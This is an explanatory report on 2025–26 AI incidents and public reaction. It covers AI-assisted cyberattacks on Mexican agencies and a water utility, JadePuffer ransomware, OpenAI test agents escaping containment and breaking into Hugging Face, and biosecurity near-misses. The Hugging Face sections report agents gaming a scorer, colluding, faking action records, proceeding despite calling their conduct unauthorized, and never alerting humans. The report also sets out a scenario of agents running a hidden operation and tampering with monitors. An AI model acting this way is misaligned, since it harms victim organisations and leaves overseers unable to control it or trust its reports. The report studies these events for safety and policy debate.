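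Some of the organisations involved dispute parts of this account. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute said they had found no sign of a breach, and the state of Jalisco said the hacker had reached only federal networks. OpenAI said its models had refused to help, whereas Gambit said the hacker had turned to ChatGPT for advice whenever Claude got stuck. The usual figure of about 75% for AI's share of the work isn't in Bloomberg's report, but appears in later accounts such as the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*. Banning the accounts may not have stopped the attacker, since Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, connects the Mexican breaches to activity in June.

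One of the nine victims was the water utility that serves Monterrey, so the attack on a Mexican water utility that made news in May 2026 was part of the same campaign. According to *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, the hacker had shown no earlier interest in the machinery that controls the water supply. The hacker asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude found a server connected to the machinery, classed it as a valuable target and tried to log in. It failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the hacker ever reached the controls.

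*What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes this as Claude recklessly starting an attack on physical equipment without being asked. This slightly overstates it, because the hacker had been asking Claude which other systems were worth searching, though Claude came up with the idea of going after the water system. Dragos was more worried about exaggeration. It had not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure by themselves, and it thought current models made industrial equipment easier for attackers to find but gave them no new abilities against it.

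On 1 July 2026, the security company Sysdig reported an attacker it named JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) called the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The agent encrypted 1,342 records on an unnamed organisation's server, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It diagnosed and fixed one failed step in 31 seconds, which Clark considered too fast for a person.

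The extortion was badly executed. The agent never saved the key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the AI may have remembered from its training data. But it is also a working address, and Clark couldn't rule out that the attacker controlled it.

The claim that AI ran the attack "from start to finish" was also an exaggeration. According to AInauten's *The 'first' AI-run ransomware attack still needed a human*, a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied stolen login details. Expel, another security company, responded calmly in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026). Less than three weeks after the first report, Sysdig announced that JadePuffer had returned with ransomware designed to destroy AI models (Clark,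 *JADEPUFFER evolves*, 2026).

| Attack | Target | Scale | AI's share of the work | Who discovered it | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state group, 2025 | About 30 companies and agencies | A handful of successful break-ins | 80–90% of tactical work | Anthropic | Front-page news for a few weeks |
| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Nine public bodies | Hundreds of millions of records | About 75% | Gambit Security | Some international coverage, official denials |
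| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 (part of the Mexican campaign) | Office network, then water controls | Access to the office network only | Most of it, but no figure | Gambit Security, with analysis by Dragos | Warnings within the industry |
| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | One organisation's database server | 1,342 encrypted records, several lost databases | The technical steps, after a person's preparations | Sysdig | Mostly specialist coverage |
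| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | More than 30 local systems | A few hours' disruption in some towns | Unknown | Local operators | National news |

The shares in the table aren't a reliable way to rank the cases, because Anthropic estimated effort, while Sysdig described which stages seemed to involve no person.

### The Minnesota water attacks

The Minnesota case comes closest to the feared attack. On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers interfered with the equipment that water utilities use to monitor and control their systems remotely. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the attack shut down the well and treatment plant in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people. For a few hours, residents had only the water already in the tower. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost its system's communications, but its crews kept the water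 running.

The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. Utilities in at least seven states reported similar incidents, and some lost water pressure or had flooding, according to The Hacker News (2026). McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that the head of Dragos couldn't recall another attack that had disrupted so many targets at once.

Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part. Stengle and Tucker don't mention it, and nothing in McLaughlin's report suggests that the hackers used it. They didn't obviously need AI, because they went after equipment open to the internet, some of it with unchanged factory passwords. An AI agent might have helped them find so many targets at once, but ordinary software can do that too.

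Attention went instead to Iran, the suspected culprit. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), and the United States was at war with Iran at the time. Even if investigators eventually find that the hackers used AI, that will only add a detail to a story people already see as being about Iran.

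### Why the attacks made so little impression

Older attacks suggest that people respond much more to disruption in their own lives than to the attackers' technical skill. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian power companies and cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers for a few hours. Security specialists regard this as a landmark because it was the first publicly confirmed cyberattack to cause a blackout. But few people outside the field remember it, or the attack a year later that briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline and was apparently meant to do lasting damage.

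In May 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline for about six days, although the criminals had not touched its controls, and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers queued for fuel and bought more than they needed, prices rose, and the White House got involved. By the end of the month, the government had issued its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

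The comparison is imperfect. The Colonial shutdown lasted six days and the Ukrainian blackout only a few hours, and a fuel shortage in the United States gets more American coverage than a blackout in Ukraine. But the Minnesota attacks also happened in the United States, and they reached the equipment itself, which the Colonial hackers didn't. They still disrupted far fewer lives than the Colonial attack, and Braham held its annual Pie Day a few days later.

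The Colonial shutdown also shows that the victim's own precautions can cause most of the damage. An AI agent may therefore be able to cause a national shock without any skill at attacking industrial equipment. It could get into an office network, as Claude did in Monterrey, and frighten the operator into switching everything off.

None of the three AI campaigns had an effect like that. A Mexican taxpayer whose records were stolen could still go to work and get water from the tap. Victims also couldn't tell whether AI had done 10% of the work or 90%. AI's share of the work was the most alarming thing about these attacks, and only the people who read the logs could see it.

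The news also came out in stages. Gambit announced the Mexican breaches on 24 February and published its technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science, and Dragos followed on 6 May. Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes officials and the public learning of it at the same time, and they never learned of the whole incident together. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed on the warning about Monterrey on 7 May in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). That reached some of the people who needed it, but WaterISAC has only about 400 members, and the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

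Such attacks are also becoming too common to be news. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers reported that a small group had used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices, which are meant to keep intruders out of networks. By September, a single Anthropic report on the misuse of its models used 37 labels for the actors the company was tracking.

The campaigns came early enough to serve as a warning. The first took place in 2025, when Claude was still making up login details, so governments had time for almost any response.

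### Who announces the attack

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) offers another explanation for the lack of interest. By the time it appeared, members of Congress and state attorneys general had demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. The essay argues that officials paid attention to this incident partly because an AI company had said it mattered. Anthropic had likewise published a separate report on the Chinese campaign, which made front pages. The news about Mexico came from a start-up, and few outlets other than specialist websites covered JadePuffer.

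The Chinese and Mexican campaigns make a fairly good test because both relied mainly on Claude, AI did most of the work in both, and the Mexican one took an enormous amount of data. The Chinese campaign, which Anthropic announced, got far more attention, even though Bloomberg covered the Mexican breaches. Anthropic's announcement may not fully explain the difference, since Chinese spies are a better story for an American newspaper than an unknown thief in Mexico, and several of the Mexican victims denied that anything had happened.

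The Hugging Face case is harder to use as evidence because it differed in more than who announced it. Nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and the essay acknowledges that they used a previously unknown security flaw. These differences might have made the attack news no matter who disclosed it.

An announcement by an AI company also doesn't seem to hold people's attention for long. According to the essay, urgency about the Chinese campaign had gone within a month. Congress held a hearing on it, but the hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud computing. Who announces an attack probably matters most when people can't see the harm, whereas Colonial Pipeline's customers could see for themselves that there was no petrol.

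If the essay is even partly right, AI companies have a lot of control over which misuses of their products become public events. Anthropic investigated the Mexican breaches but apparently never published a dedicated report on them. It may have had good reasons, such as an unfinished investigation. But companies would have less discretion if an independent body published findings on every serious incident, as air accident investigators do.

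### More AI as the remedy

People alarmed by AI cyberattacks may well conclude that they need more AI to defend themselves. Anthropic argued for this in the same document that revealed the Chinese campaign. It justified continuing to develop and release models that hackers can misuse on this scale by saying that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers "also make it crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data from the case. Anthropic expected the attackers' techniques to spread, so it urged security teams to start using AI to detect and respond to threats.

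The argument has some force. If an attacking agent can fix its own mistakes in 31 seconds, a security team that reads its alerts the next morning will be too slow. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws in their own software before they release it, when attackers don't yet have a copy. McLaughlin reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is already funding work on AI agents that would protect water systems in real time.

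But AI can't easily help the places where an attack would disrupt the most lives. Much of the equipment in water plants is decades old. Before operators can install a fix, the manufacturer has to certify it and the plant may have to shut down, and sometimes no fix exists. An AI system that finds flaws faster would give these operators a longer list of problems they can't solve. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had kept remote monitoring technology out of his own system because securing it would cost too much. Changing the factory passwords, which doesn't require AI, would also have protected some of the utilities that the hackers attacked in July.

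Anthropic and the security companies that publicise these attacks sell the products they recommend. Their advice may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to check whether a simpler measure would work as well.

A more basic objection is that the argument for AI defence would justify building a more capable model every time attackers got hold of a better one, however dangerous the models had become in other ways. The AI governance researchers who proposed the eight conditions for a warning shot expect most of the backlash after a cyberattack to turn into support for AI defence. They think the argument might lose its appeal if severe disruption continued and people began to doubt that AI defence could keep up.

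After the July attacks, the debate was mostly about money. The American Water Works Association asked Congress for more cybersecurity funding. Its head of federal relations, Kevin Morley, told McLaughlin that the country couldn't stop hackers from targeting it, just as it couldn't stop a hurricane, so it had to manage its weaknesses and be ready to recover. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, doubted that another attack would get the problem fixed. Senior officials would first have to ask people who were already angry about data centres and rising prices to pay more for electricity and water.

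## Rogue agents and accidents inside AI labs

An AI agent can escape its developer's control in two ways. It can break out of a test, do some damage, and stop when engineers shut the test down. Or it can keep running somewhere, possibly inside the company that built it, where nobody can find it or switch it off. Four leading companies disclosed test accidents in 2026, but no company or government has reported an agent that survived outside anyone's control.

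Rogue agents and accidents inside AI labs would both be losses of control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how the public and officials react to one.

### How the July break-in became public

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face didn't know which model the agent ran on or who had sent it. The company assumed there was an attacker, compared the break-in to the AI-run attacks that security specialists had predicted, and told law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the break-in to an unknown attacker.

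At first, OpenAI didn't know who was responsible either. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 20 July its staff traced the attack to models they were testing. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to pass a hacking test.

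Attribution is often difficult in AI incidents, but here the developer confessed. Hugging Face had already worked out that the intruder was an AI agent. Without the confession, though, people would probably have remembered the break-in as another case of misuse by an anonymous hacker with a good tool.

More details came out over the next five weeks. Other AI executives pressed OpenAI to explain itself, and a spokesperson told Fortune that this was "an important moment for AI safety" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In early August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" on national television (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*).

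On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and the safety research group Redwood Research published a 91-page one at OpenAI's invitation. The reports showed that the incident was much larger than people had thought. About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, not one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files.

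The explanation of the agents' behaviour also changed. In July, OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

That same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Gwern writes that a warning shot is a conclusion, and OpenAI, which was responsible for the incident, had now drawn that conclusion publicly.

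### The alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's August report also revealed that its staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one team noticed agents getting onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. After an outage in early July, the security team fixed several faults and restarted the tests, and the attack followed within days.

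OpenAI says the people who led the July repairs didn't know how significant the earlier sightings were, which is believable in a large company. It means OpenAI had something like a private warning shot and treated it as maintenance. Outsiders didn't know about it, so they couldn't object.

Other developers then searched their own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic found a fourth case of its own in September, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed, and a wider search of 481 million found no more. Also in September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini models had hacked three companies.

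Government testers also found problems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests, according to an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

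The incidents differed more than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier meant to contain them. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. That seems more like an ordinary accident, although Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they encountered were real.

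The repeated disclosures made it harder to dismiss what happened in July as a fluke at one careless company, but they may also have made such incidents seem normal. Kokotajlo thought a series of smaller events might change minds, but that can only happen if people are still paying attention by the fourth or fifth.

### What officials did

Congress was already interested in the subject. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models, including the models' implications for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models and AI agents on 4 June (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026).

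The subcommittee's leaders, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August. They wanted to know how the models had got round the safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

Fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI a much angrier letter on the same day (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve eleven categories of records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

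This last request is a strange form of backlash, because such tests are one of the main ways a company learns how dangerous a model is. If OpenAI stopped testing but kept building models, it would avoid another embarrassing escape but know less about how dangerous its models were.

Even sooner, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. They cited the Hugging Face incident as an example when they introduced the bill. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The incident therefore can't have inspired the bill. The sponsors had a proposal ready when a suitable problem appeared, much as Kingdon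 describes.

The bill also requires companies to report only a short list of serious events, and only if they happen outside structured testing. The incident that the sponsors cited happened during a test of OpenAI's models, so the company might not have had to report it.

Other politicians wanted information. On 10 August, 29 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, and House Democrats pushed for both chief executives to testify under oath, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. Rep. Greg Casar, who had led the congressional letters, called both companies' replies insufficient, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). He gave the companies until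 15 September to send better ones.

In his letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the company had released no logs and hadn't said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. Nearly all of his questions were about security and disclosure, but he also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it could guarantee that nothing like this would happen again. He wrote that the company's reply didn't address that question.

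The Kill Switch Act had not become law by early December. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so from January they will run the committees that can compel the testimony members of their party demanded.

The most direct slowdown came from OpenAI itself. It locked away the research model that had led the attack, postponed some large training runs and delayed its next major model, Astra. The delay was short. In October the news agency AFP described an engineer using GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809, and by mid-November OpenAI had released a newer version.

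Some of the industry instead responded to the loss of control by calling for more AI with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia had formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

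### How many people noticed

The incident made a strong impression on officials and on people who follow AI. The best evidence about everyone else comes from Engagious, a research firm that was testing political messages at the time. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script.

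In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberal participants found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In its new script, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants in the August groups had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals. People brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though a line in the script conceding that AI risk sounds like science fiction had encouraged this.

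Focus groups are small and don't represent the country, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the results are weak evidence of the effect's size. The first groups had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the story seems to have changed what people believed about the danger more than what they wanted the government to do.

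Still, the result is useful because it separates two parts of salience, showing that the event had high resonance but low visibility. Three or four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, despite letters from Congress and a television interview, most of these people didn't know the story until a moderator told them. No national poll seems to have measured awareness of the break-in, so it's hard to say how typical they were.

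In a YouGov poll of the British public, 56% said that when an AI system breaks into other organisations during a test, the company that built and deployed it bears the most responsibility. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company that suffered the breach. To prevent such incidents, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage and 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, while 24% favoured industry self-regulation.

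YouGov described the incidents to its respondents, so the survey can't show how many had heard of them. It does suggest that people distinguish between attributing damage to AI and blaming AI for it. They can accept that an AI system did the damage and still think a company should be sued, which leads to rules about liability and testing. Such rules wouldn't necessarily slow the development of more capable systems.

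### What the September polls can and cannot show

On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Although this looks like the effect of a warning shot, opinion on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives may not have changed since March. The September survey found that 53% expected more harm than good, compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's March survey of the same name, which had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

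The share of people who expected more harm than good from AI had already risen 11 points before any of the summer's incidents, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. People were also becoming more worried about jobs during that period.

One explanation is that the two questions are about different things. A break-in at a company most people have never heard of could make someone more afraid for humanity without changing their view of the chatbot that helps with their emails. Another is that concern about survival was already high. Quinnipiac's March release includes no question about survival, so these polls can't show whether 73% was a rise.

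Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the July incident, because other prominent warnings about AI soon followed. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

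Quinnipiac introduced its results as coming after "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could mean the break-ins, the resignations or both. Resignations on principle are a strong signal, so they could have raised concern even without the Hugging Face incident. The resignations could also have been partly a result of the summer's incidents, in which case some of their effect should be attributed to what happened in July. Later polls have the same problem, including the AP-NORC survey in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

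A survey that had asked the same question about survival in June, August and October would have helped. The closest thing is probably Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey from August, before the resignations. It found that 46% were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024, although confidence had fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. But these changes took place over nearly two years, and the incident was a month old.

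### Publicity, negligence or a real loss of control

Some people thought OpenAI's July statement was advertising. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that describing AI as "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model.

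They have a point about the presentation. OpenAI announced the break-in as a partnership with its victim and praised the models' state-of-the-art abilities. It also said its own security team had discovered the activity, but didn't mention that the discovery came about a week after the attack and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

But a company can describe a real disaster in a flattering way. Hugging Face had detected and reported the intrusion before anybody connected it with OpenAI, so to stage it, OpenAI would have had to get Hugging Face's help or commit a crime against it. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that no publicity would be worth the risk of a model that attacks other companies. The August report was also poor advertising, because it admitted that staff had let the tests continue after an alert and that the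 agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems too.

Other sceptics say that a program has no intentions, so the only intent came from the people who wrote the prompt. OpenAI has made this difficult to check because, as Forlini notes, its report leaves out the instructions the agents received. Casar has asked for them. The instructions would matter a lot if they told the agents to succeed by any means, though they matter less to Hugging Face, which lost control of part of its systems either way.

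Negligence is a much better explanation than publicity. Hutchins thinks the main problem was that OpenAI removed safeguards, ran the models in a badly sealed environment and didn't watch them closely enough to stop them. OpenAI's findings about May and June mostly support his view. A commenter on the EA Forum reasonably asked why the company hadn't run the tests on a machine with no internet connection.

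Carelessness explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked another company. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which may have taught them to do it again. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. About 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. According to Casar's letter, none of the agents alerted a human.

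Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the training also produced agents that cheat, hide it and recruit others, a more secure environment would mainly delay similar incidents, yet readers who blame only the environment will want just that fix.

METR and Redwood's evidence is also limited. OpenAI chose them and gave their researchers six days on its premises. The researchers focused on a single week in July, so they couldn't say much about what came before or after.

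### Why nobody reacted in April

Very similar events had already happened. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that the model had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without anyone telling it to. The disclosure drew hardly any reaction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* attributes this to the episode being presented deep inside a 244-page technical document.

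Length can't have helped, but the lack of a victim probably mattered more. In April, nobody outside Anthropic had lost anything, so there was no second company to report a crime or appear on television. In August, by contrast, politicians could write to OpenAI about a named company that had suffered harm. A few unwanted web posts lack the identifiable victims of Birkland's focusing events.

Two OpenAI announcements provide a rough test of this. On 20 July, the day before it confessed to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described a separate incident in which a model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions the GitHub incident near the end. OpenAI announced both incidents prominently, so its authority can't explain why the attorneys general wrote about Hugging Face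 and not GitHub. The comparison is imperfect because the Hugging Face story was larger, came a day later and would have drawn attention away from almost any other news.

Timing may also have mattered. In April, an escape looked like one more surprising ability in a new model. By late July, people had heard about AI-run ransomware and the Mexican breaches, and members of Congress had been briefed on what such models could do. Some of those ignored incidents may have helped officials understand the next one faster.

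### An agent that nobody can switch off

The July agents stopped when OpenAI shut down their tests. In February, the Institute for Security and Technology had proposed a five-level scale for loss of control, in which the crucial question is whether people can still stop the system. IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), by one of the scale's designers, explains that people can still reverse the situation at level 3 but begin to lose that ability at level 4. Signs of level 4 include active concealment, real harm and a system that works against its safety mechanisms.

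The outcome of the July incident was no worse than level 3. OpenAI ended the tests, and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are now encrypted and out of use. But the model's behaviour showed all three signs of level 4 to some degree.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes how the worse kind of event might develop in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Agents inside an AI company would set up a hidden operation on its computers and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw in newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more and more of its work, including the development of future AI, to agents that had joined the hidden operation. In late August, she thought the leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

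The investigator describes this as her own forecast. It depends on agents having a reason to persist, and wanting to pass one test may not give them one. But some of the July agents had already stopped working on their own tasks to help the group, and a few risked failing a task so that others could learn something.

If such an operation succeeded, few people would see it, at least at first, because there would be no outside victim and the company's own monitoring might show false records. An employee might notice computing power that nobody could account for, but would have to persuade colleagues that it wasn't a bug, after a summer in which staff had seen strange agent activity and let the tests continue. Once someone had proof, the operation would be easy to attribute, but by then it might be late to respond, especially if the company relied on the same agents to investigate.

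Cotra calls the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and weren't trying very hard to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have covered their tracks better if they had expected human investigators. They were in Kokotajlo's narrow range of agents capable enough to do damage but clumsy enough to fail, partly because of how OpenAI happened to score a test.

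The next warning may therefore have to come from someone who looks for problems before anyone is harmed. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

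## Biosecurity near-misses

Nobody falls ill in a biosecurity near-miss, because the attempt fails or the authorities stop it first. The public therefore learns about it only if someone who knows decides to talk, and most of those people have good reasons not to.

Some near-misses may already have happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The same research could also have led to vaccines or painkillers. Anthropic had the conversations but didn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, so it couldn't say whether the cases were near-misses.

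### From a flagged conversation to a courtroom

If an AI company's software flags a conversation in which a user seems to be planning to make a toxin, only the user and a few employees know at first, and the employees may not be able to tell whether the threat is real. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

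Part of the conversation may also be missing. In one of Anthropic's cases, a reseller gave researchers access to Claude through a service that didn't store what they wrote, and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Neither Anthropic nor the competitor would have seen the whole exchange.

If the employees are worried, they tell the company's security staff, lawyers and perhaps its executives. The company can then close the account without telling anyone outside. It could publish an anonymised description, but its users expect privacy, the details might help imitators, and headlines would connect its product with biological weapons. Individual employees usually have to keep these cases confidential.

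CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received detailed answers. OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the police, and American law didn't require it to. The requests had surged after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, about a year before the newspaper published the story. It is unclear how many users were dangerous and how many were just testing the chatbot.

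Anthropic did publish its cases, and said it knew of no private company that had done so before. It left out the names of institutions, countries and biological agents, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them. The timing was awkward for its reputation because, according to WDBO, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in protest two days earlier.

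Some coverage claimed more than Anthropic had. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models to develop biological weapons. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "several potential plots", though it also explained that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably see this coverage as a reason to publish less next time.

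The next step is to tell the police or an intelligence agency, but a company may decide not to, even when the danger is real. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting.

Once investigators are involved, more people know about the plot, but fewer of them can talk about it. Police may keep quiet because they don't want to warn accomplices or spoil a prosecution. Intelligence agencies classify information to protect how they got it. American courts can also forbid a company from revealing that investigators have asked for a user's records.

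The public would most likely learn of a near-miss through a court case, but many plots would never reach court. According to Fortune (2026), a 1989 American law bans developing or possessing biological agents for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who have dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they planned to build a weapon. Prosecutors may therefore not need to show what the defendant asked a chatbot. A guilty plea avoids a trial, and if there is a trial, the judge can seal the technical evidence. A user who only asked questions may be hard to charge.

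Even scientists who test chatbots for these dangers are careful about what they share. MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes a demonstration that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, helped prepare in 2023. A colleague showed it to officials at a White House meeting. According to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, another scientist would describe his results only anonymously because he feared for his career.

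### How long earlier cases took to explain

Three incidents from before modern AI show how slowly the truth can come out, even when many people have seen the effects.

| Event | First explanation | How the public learned the cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella poisonings in The Dalles, Oregon, September–October 1984 | Careless food handling by restaurant workers | The leader of a religious commune accused his former aides in September 1985 | About a year |
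| Anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, April 1979 | Contaminated meat | President Boris Yeltsin blamed the military in May 1992 | 13 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax release in Tokyo, summer 1993 | A bad smell of unknown origin | Members of the cult testified in court in May 1996 | Almost 3 years |

The Oregon attack made 751 people ill, and health officials investigated it thoroughly. A local congressman accused the commune in a speech five months later, but he had no proof and few people believed him. The truth emerged because the commune's leaders fell out. The health investigators didn't publish their full account until 1997, partly because they feared inspiring imitators.

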